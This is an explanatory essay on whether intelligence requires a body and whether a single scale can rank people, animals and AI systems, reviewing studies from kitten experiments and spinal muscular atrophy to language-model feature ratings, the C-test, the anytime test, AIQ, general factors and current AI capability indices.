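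Other researchers struggled to replicate some of these results, especially those with the kittens. One team suspected that the riders were paying less attention. It gave some riding kittens toy cars to watch and let others start their own cart by raising their heads. Both groups learnt to judge depth, while kittens that had the same light but less to hold their attention did not. Inattention could also explain the result with separate eyes, if the kittens paid less attention whenever they rode. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* mentions another possibility, that the riders saw exactly what the walkers saw but hadn't learnt to connect it with their own movements.

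Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three roles that activity might have in learning to perceive: it might help, be causally necessary, or be part of the learning itself. The original experiment seemed to show that walking was necessary for learning to judge depth. The toy-car experiment suggests that walking only helps. An embodied theorist can reply, as Bermejo and colleagues do, that the kittens watching the cars were passive only in that they couldn't walk, since they still moved their heads and chose where to look.

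### Children who can hardly move

Spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles but leaves the senses intact. Without treatment, children with type 1 never sit unaided, and those with type 2 sit but never walk. If children acquire intelligence by exploring the world with their bodies, these children should fall behind their peers intellectually, especially those with type 1.

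*Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviewed nine studies. Three found normal cognition, three found above-average results in some respects, and three found below-average results. The largest study of intelligence tested 96 children and adolescents, 18 of them with type 1 of the disease. Their intelligence was normal and did not differ by type, and the adolescents did better than healthy controls. However, 128 of the 261 patients originally identified had died, mostly those with type 1, and some of the survivors classed as type 1 were borderline cases.

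In a smaller study of spatial memory, an experimenter hid a toy in one of three cups and turned the table 180 degrees. Twelve two-year-olds with type 2 found the toy as well as healthy children did. This counts against the claim that children need to crawl or walk to develop a basic sense of space.

The evidence on type 1 is less favourable. In one study, twelve children with type 1 matched pairs of pictures or symbols by looking at them while a device tracked their eyes. They did as well as healthy children on the simplest task but were slower and less accurate on three harder ones. Polido and colleagues caution that some of the children may have been unfamiliar with the equipment.

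New drugs allow many children with type 1 to live longer and move more. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) assessed 32 treated children aged 18 to 30 months. Fourteen scored below 85 on the cognitive scale, compared with about five expected in a typical group of that size. Hand skills had a correlation of 0.65 with cognitive scores and 0.75 with language, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. General motor function had no significant relation to cognitive scores.

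This correlation may mean that handling objects helps a child acquire intelligence, but there are other possible explanations. Many tests for toddlers require them to use their hands, so weak hands can directly lower a cognitive score. Spinal muscular atrophy may also affect the brain. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* says it remains unclear whether the missing protein or limited exploration lowers these children's IQ. The correlation also can't show whether hand skills improve cognition or brighter children use their hands more.

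Together, the studies are good evidence that children can develop normal intelligence without walking. They don't show that a body is unnecessary, because all these children could see, hear and feel, and even the weakest had a body that other people held and moved.

### Concepts learnt from words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts and responded to them much as sighted people do. This weakens the claim that each concept depends on the sense that detects what it refers to. But blind people have other senses, and Xu and colleagues point out that touch can supply some of what sight would. A language model trained only on text has no senses, so it gives a clearer test of what one can learn from words.

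Xu and colleagues compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a word is, how strongly people experience it by smell, and how much they act on it with their hands. The table counts the comparisons with no sign that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

| Type of feature | Examples | Comparisons without a shortfall |
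|---|---|---|
| Not specific to a sense or movement | Pleasantness, size, ease of imagining | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | Sight, smell, touch | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Actions with the hands, feet or mouth | 2 of 20 |

Language therefore seems to convey a flower's pleasantness better than its smell. To explain the weak motor results, Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe movements in words, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

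All six sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text. It improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with vision. The two models also differ in other ways, so Xu and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the images. If images explain the improvement, training on them closed part of the gap without giving the model a body.

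Later work closed more of the gap between language models and people. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings of English words. The correlation between how the model and people organised 1,572 words by their sensory and motor features rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of sensory features also improved on English words and on features of movement.

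This improvement may not amount to an understanding of smell or touch. When Wu and colleagues trained a version with questions and answers, its ratings improved little, so much of the gain depended on training on the same task. An embodied theorist can add that the model learnt from people who had smelt and touched things. Ma and Narayanan could call learning from these people's ratings grounding, because the ratings link words to things outside the text.

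Language models differ from people much more when the models choose what to mention. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories and compared how often models and people used each category for each word. The models relied more on verbal associations than people did, and mentioned emotions and inner states less.

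| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated correlation between two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties freely | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Rating words on named features | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Larger models gave more human-like ratings but not reliably more human-like lists of properties. The models also resembled one another more than people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do unless someone asks for it.

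These results support the claim about the human kind of intelligence. But they don't show that the missing body causes the difference, because companies also train chatbots to give informative answers, which could favour definitions and related words over feelings. They also don't show that the models lack intelligence, because a system could solve a hard problem about justice without associating the word with the same feelings that people do.

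### Mathematics, software and robots

Programs without bodies provide the strongest evidence against the claim that only something with a body can *have* intelligence. ChatGPT supplied the main idea for solving a 60-year-old problem posed by Erdős. Ma and Narayanan cite other programs that discovered new algorithms or predicted the shapes of proteins, and a language model that taught itself to use software tools. A mathematical proof is especially good evidence because people can check it without knowing who or what produced it. Anyone who says that intelligence requires a body must either hold that finding such a proof doesn't require intelligence or count the computer as a body.

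Embodied theorists have a stronger argument about how intelligence is acquired. Language models learnt from texts written by people with bodies, so they may have inherited the results of bodily experience. On this view, acquiring intelligence depends on someone having had a body, but not necessarily the machine. One of the Go programs that Ma and Narayanan cite is a partial counterexample, since it learnt to play from the rules and its own trial and error, without studying human games. It is only partial because Go is a narrow task with a clear winner, and people invented it.

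Physical tasks seem to give some support to the view that intelligence needs a body. Ma and Narayanan accept Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and mathematics are fairly easy for computers, while grasping an object, which people do without thinking, takes a lot of computation. If skill with objects is part of intelligence, a system that can only prove theorems lacks part of it. But the paradox is about machines that have bodies, and the difficulty of controlling a robot's hand shows only that having a body isn't enough, which Fellous and colleagues accept. It doesn't show that other kinds of thought need a body.

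A robot that could tidy any kitchen would show that a body is useful for that task, but not that intelligence needs one. A better test would compare two copies of the same model, one given experience in a robot and the other given the same amount of additional training without a body. If the copy trained in a robot then did better at mathematics or at planning in unfamiliar situations, that would support the claim that a body helps a system acquire general intelligence. Equal results would count against the claim, at least for models that have already learnt from human text.

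The claim that the human kind of intelligence needs a body is easier to defend. Pothos and Widdows list embodiment among the ingredients of the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. They see two current limitations in chatbots, the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. She recommends studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. She also warns against repeating the mistake people made in the early 1900s with Clever Hans, a horse who appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements his questioners unknowingly made.

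## Whether one scale can rank people, animals and machines

If machines have an alien kind of intelligence, we may not be able to compare it with ours using a single number. Legg and Hutter offered their measure for arbitrary machines, and it gives a bee, a person and a chess program one score each. Bruiger's survival-based account, by contrast, holds that every living species is by definition smart enough for its current niche. If intelligence is only that, it gives us no basis for ranking a person above a bee.

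Bruiger also doubts that a fair comparison is possible in practice. Species differ in their senses and abilities, and the people who test animals choose tasks and rewards that reflect human goals. He argues that a test can measure only how well a subject does the tasks it contains.

Two species can each be smart enough for their niche without being equally intelligent, just as two people can pass the same driving test even though one drives much better. Bruiger says that humans evolved to fit a wide range of changing conditions, which suggests ranking species by the breadth of their niches. But a universal scale would seem to need a completely general niche, and he doubts that such a niche means anything.

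Even within one species, the way a test collects answers can distort the result. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking. He could answer only slowly and with special equipment, so a conventional test would have badly underrated him.

### The C-test

The first tests based on Kolmogorov complexity came before the universal measure. José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published the C-test, or comprehension test, in 1998. It asks for the next letter in a series, as some IQ tests do, but its authors calculated the difficulty of each item instead of judging it by how many people got it wrong. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives these examples:

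| Difficulty | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first series moves forward three letters at a time. The second interleaves two series, one running backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and the other skipping every second letter (a, c, e, g).

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the C-test uses a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that also counts running time:

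Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(steps p takes to produce x) }

A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a value of 20, and a 15-bit program that runs for 16 steps has a value of 19. Once we find a program with a value of 19, any program with a lower value must have fewer than 19 bits and finish within 2^19 steps. The number of programs left to try is therefore finite, but it may be very large. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, report that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test required running over 2 trillion programs.

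A series such as 2, 4, 6, 8 can also have several reasonable continuations. The C-test reduces this problem by using only series whose simplest explanation has no alternative of similar complexity.

When people took the C-test, their results followed the calculated difficulty and correlated with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. This is good evidence that the C-test measures something similar to IQ in people. But in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on IQ questions. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) concluded that the C-test couldn't be universal either, and might cover only part of intelligence. The psychologist Douglas Detterman later challenged AI researchers to evaluate their systems with IQ tests, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied with *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*.

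The C-test's score also depends on how the tester weights the difficulty levels. The share of correct answers at each difficulty h is multiplied by h^e, where the tester chooses e, and the results are added up. Suppose Ann solves 90 per cent of the items at difficulty 9, 60 per cent at 12 and 10 per cent at 14, while Ben solves 60, 50 and 40 per cent. If e is 0, all difficulties count equally and Ann leads by 1.6 to 1.5. If e is 1, Ben leads by 17.0 to 16.7.

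### The anytime test

Because predicting letters requires no exploration or planning, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted an interactive test that could measure any system, fast or slow, and give a usable score whenever someone stopped it. Their project ran from September 2009 to December 2011. According to anYnt's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, its ultimate goal was a practical way to measure apes, humans and machines universally.

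They started from Legg and Hutter's formula but thought that sampling environments by its weights would make a poor test. They estimated that the sixteen or so simplest environments hold about 95 per cent of the weight, so a genius who was bad at very simple things would score badly. Many environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't distinguish between agents.

Choosing complex environments isn't enough to make the test hard. An environment's complex part might appear only after one exact sequence of 20 actions, each chosen from two options. An agent choosing at random would have less than one chance in a million of finding that part, and would otherwise see only simple behavior.

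Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require environments in which an agent can always affect its future rewards and a random agent averages zero reward. In one of their examples, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of three cells. The agent presses one of three buttons, one for each cell, and earns 1 for the cell with the white ball, −1 for the cell with the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. The white ball appears in the first cell half the time and the black ball never does, so always pressing the first button earns 0.5 on average, while always pressing either of the others earns −0.25. Pressing at random earns 0 on average, and following the white ball earns 1.

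The full test works as follows:

1. The first environment has a complexity of 1 and lasts one microsecond.
2. The test records the agent's average reward there, between −1 and 1.
3. Complexity rises or falls in proportion to half the reward. At complexity 8, a reward of 0.5 raises it to 10, and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 6.
4. The next environment lasts half as long again, and no environment appears twice.
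5. The score is the mean reward over all the environments so far.

The third step prevents an agent from cheating by failing slightly on purpose to return to easy environments and collect high rewards there. Complexity falls only in proportion to the negative reward, so the agent loses too much reward in getting back to easy environments for this to work.

The rule for time is less satisfactory. Fifty environments take about 21 minutes, but 35 of them last less than a second each. Someone who needs a second for each action can act only in the last 15 and so can score at most 0.3. A program that needs a millisecond can act in 32 environments and score up to 0.64. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed should count, and that it counts for more in a shorter test. They also allow a tester who knows something about the agent to start with longer periods. But if people start at one second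 and programs at one microsecond, they are taking different tests.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) estimates an agent's universal intelligence from its performance in thousands of randomly generated environments.

Legg and Veness's reference machine runs BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols. Each program takes the agent's actions as input, and its first output is the reward and its second is the observation. For example, the program `,..` reads an action and writes it twice, so the agent's action directly determines its reward. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, because otherwise every environment would be deterministic.

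They generate programs by choosing bits at random until a program ends. Each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so the sampling sets the weights without calculating K. If several programs produce the same environment, they all add to its weight. Another random bit decides whether to reverse the rewards, which gives an agent that acts at random a score of zero.

The table shows how the two tests replaced the parts of the measure that nobody could compute or carry out.

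| Universal measure | Anytime test | AIQ |
|---|---|---|
| All computable environments | A finite selection, adapted to the agent | A random sample of BF programs |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Program length plus the logarithm of the longest response time | The chance of drawing the program |
| Endless interaction, with total reward at most 1 | Timed periods, with rewards averaged | Trials of fixed length, with rewards from −100 to 100 |
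| Programs that may never finish | A limit on the interactions used to calculate complexity | Programs discarded after 1,000 steps without a response |

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each. In trials of 100,000 rounds, they ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. **Random** chose its actions at random and scored zero.
2. **Freq** usually repeated the action with the best average reward and ignored its observations.
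3. **Q(0)** was a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation.
4. **Q(λ)** also used each reward to update its estimates for earlier actions.
5. **HLQ(λ)** adjusted its own learning rate as well.
6. **MC-AIXI** was a computable approximation of AIXI.

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials MC-AIXI ranked lower, because its detailed model of the environment took longer to learn. The ranking therefore depends partly on the length of the trial, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid choosing by making it depend on the environment.

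The agents' ranking hardly changed when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the reference machine's tape or reversed the order of observation and reward. This is encouraging, but all the variants were similar versions of one machine. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point and say that researchers need to try other machines. The result doesn't contradict the theorems about perverse reference machines, because those theorems concern what is possible with some machine rather than what happens with an ordinary one.

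AIQ can compare learning programs, but in this form it is too long for people to take. At four seconds per action, 10,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each would take a person about 127 years.

### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave twenty university staff and PhD students, aged 20 to 50, a simplified version of the anytime test that didn't adapt to the player or take speed into account. Each person took a test with seven exercises, and the researchers ran Q-learning on the same twenty tests.

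In each exercise the player moved between cells, with three cells in the first exercise and nine in the last. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved by repeating a fixed series of actions. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see both but didn't know which was which. Each exercise lasted from 20 to 80 moves, for a total of 350 moves. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given them an unfair hint.

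| | Q-learning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Standard deviation | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.444 | −0.257 |

The difference between the means for people and Q-learning wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.506). Both did worse as the movements of Good and Evil became more complex. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured this complexity by how much a standard compression program could shorten the movement patterns. The correlation was weaker for people, possibly because they carried over what they had learned from one exercise to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

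Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they said the test must have failed to capture the real difference between it and people. They concluded that a test might work for people and for machines separately and still be unable to place both on one scale. They mainly blamed the universal distribution, because it favours very simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction. They wanted environments that react to the agent and reward social skills and knowledge built up over time.

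Legg and Veness offered a narrower explanation. The test generated its environments with simple random rules instead of sampling programs from a universal machine, and they suspected that the patterns this produces suit algorithms better than people. If they are right, the result is evidence against this version of the test but not against the universal measure.

The preparation also differed. The people got written instructions. For Q-learning, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried 400 combinations of settings, running each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, and chose the best. That is 4 billion steps of practice, although only the two chosen settings carried over to the test. On Chollet's definition, similar scores after such different preparation wouldn't mean similar intelligence.

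If researchers reject an intelligence test whenever its results surprise them, the test can never correct their expectations. Early thermometers posed a similar problem, since people could check them only against what felt warm. People came to trust thermometers over their own senses because the readings agreed with one another and fitted physical laws. No universal intelligence test has yet earned that kind of trust.

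Hernández-Orallo later argued that the tests had generalised the C-test in the wrong way. The program that produces a letter series is also the solution, so the task and its solution are equally complex, but in an interactive environment their complexity can differ greatly. He therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the length of the shortest policy that does acceptably well. An agent whose program is 80 bits long then cannot succeed at any task with a difficulty above 80, so adding up its results over all difficulties gives a finite total. Harder tasks no longer have to count for less, but someone still has to choose which tasks represent each difficulty.

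### General factors in people, animals and AI models

A single scale would be easier to defend if abilities were positively correlated. In people they are, and Spearman's *g* is the statistical factor that summarises those correlations.

*The evolution of general intelligence*, the 2017 paper by Burkart and colleagues that Bruiger quotes, adds that human *g* has a clear genetic foundation and correlates with brain features such as cortical thickness. Bruiger also reports the criticism that *g* is little more than a name for the correlations it is supposed to explain.

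A general factor describes differences within a population and needn't correspond to anything inside one mind. For example, among children aged five to fifteen, taller children tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but no child has a single capacity that produces both.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no single ability affects every test.

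The *g* factor also depends on who is in the population. A thousand identical copies of one person would show no *g*, because their abilities wouldn't vary, yet each copy would be as intelligent as the original.

Researchers look for two kinds of general factor in animals. One is among individuals of the same species, as when mice that do well in mazes also tend to do well on odour tests. The other, which they call *G*, is among species. Burkart and colleagues found the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but said that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor measures it, particularly in primates. A mouse that is calm in the laboratory, for example, might do better on every test for that reason alone. A general factor among mice also doesn't justify comparing a mouse with a monkey, because the abilities that vary together may differ between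 species.

Language models' scores on different tests are also strongly correlated. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed one leaderboard of 1,232 models and another of 88, and found a single factor that accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The number of factors therefore depends partly on the models and tasks researchers choose.

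These correlations help predict how a new language model will do on a familiar kind of test. They are weak evidence of one underlying ability, because models vary in size and training, and greater size or more training tends to raise many scores at once, as age does in children. The evidence is also weak because many models on a leaderboard are modified versions of one another. Adding chess programs and walking robots to the population would weaken the correlations, since Deep Blue can't answer questions and most chatbots can't walk.

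### Indices and profiles

Researchers who evaluate AI now mostly use scales built for narrower purposes. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks using a statistical method related to item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who answered different questions. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model is expected to score higher the further its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models that were tested on both.

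If the index scores one model at 150 and another at 165, that doesn't mean the second is 10 per cent more capable, because the zero point is arbitrary. Likewise, 20 °C isn't twice as warm as 10 °C.

The index can track language models over time, even after older benchmarks become too easy, but it can't rank people or animals alongside them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe pointed out that difficulty estimated from past results depends on who took the test. Benchmarks that are hard for models can be easy for people, and vice versa, so a single difficulty value for each benchmark wouldn't fit both groups. The index also reflects what the available benchmarks cover.

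*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, and each contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

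This profile shows where a machine falls short of a person, which the Epoch index can't do. It is of little use for measuring abilities that exceed human ones or that people lack, and it would be a poor test for a bat. The total can also mislead. A machine that got no marks for storing memories and full marks for everything else would score 90 per cent, even though it couldn't remember the next day what it had learnt.

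A third approach measures separate abilities instead of giving one total score. Hernández-Orallo earlier proposed, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, describing AI systems by 14 abilities that might occur separately. In a related approach, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025), including Hernández-Orallo, rate each question on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning, attention and various kinds of knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They applied the scales to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models.

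Suppose a question demands level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in knowledge. A model at level 3 in reasoning and level 5 in knowledge will probably fail, although its average is higher than the question's. Its profile shows that its reasoning is too weak, and can also predict results on questions the model hasn't seen. A question's levels don't depend on which people or models have answered it, so testing a new model doesn't change them. The scales were made for written questions, so they can't yet compare a language model with a crow or a walking robot.

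Ability profiles can rank two systems only when one is at least as good as the other on every scale. If 18 abilities varied independently, this would happen for about one pair in 131,000. It happens much more often when abilities are positively correlated, as they are among people and among language models. When each system is better on some scale, someone has to decide how much each ability counts before saying which system is more intelligent.
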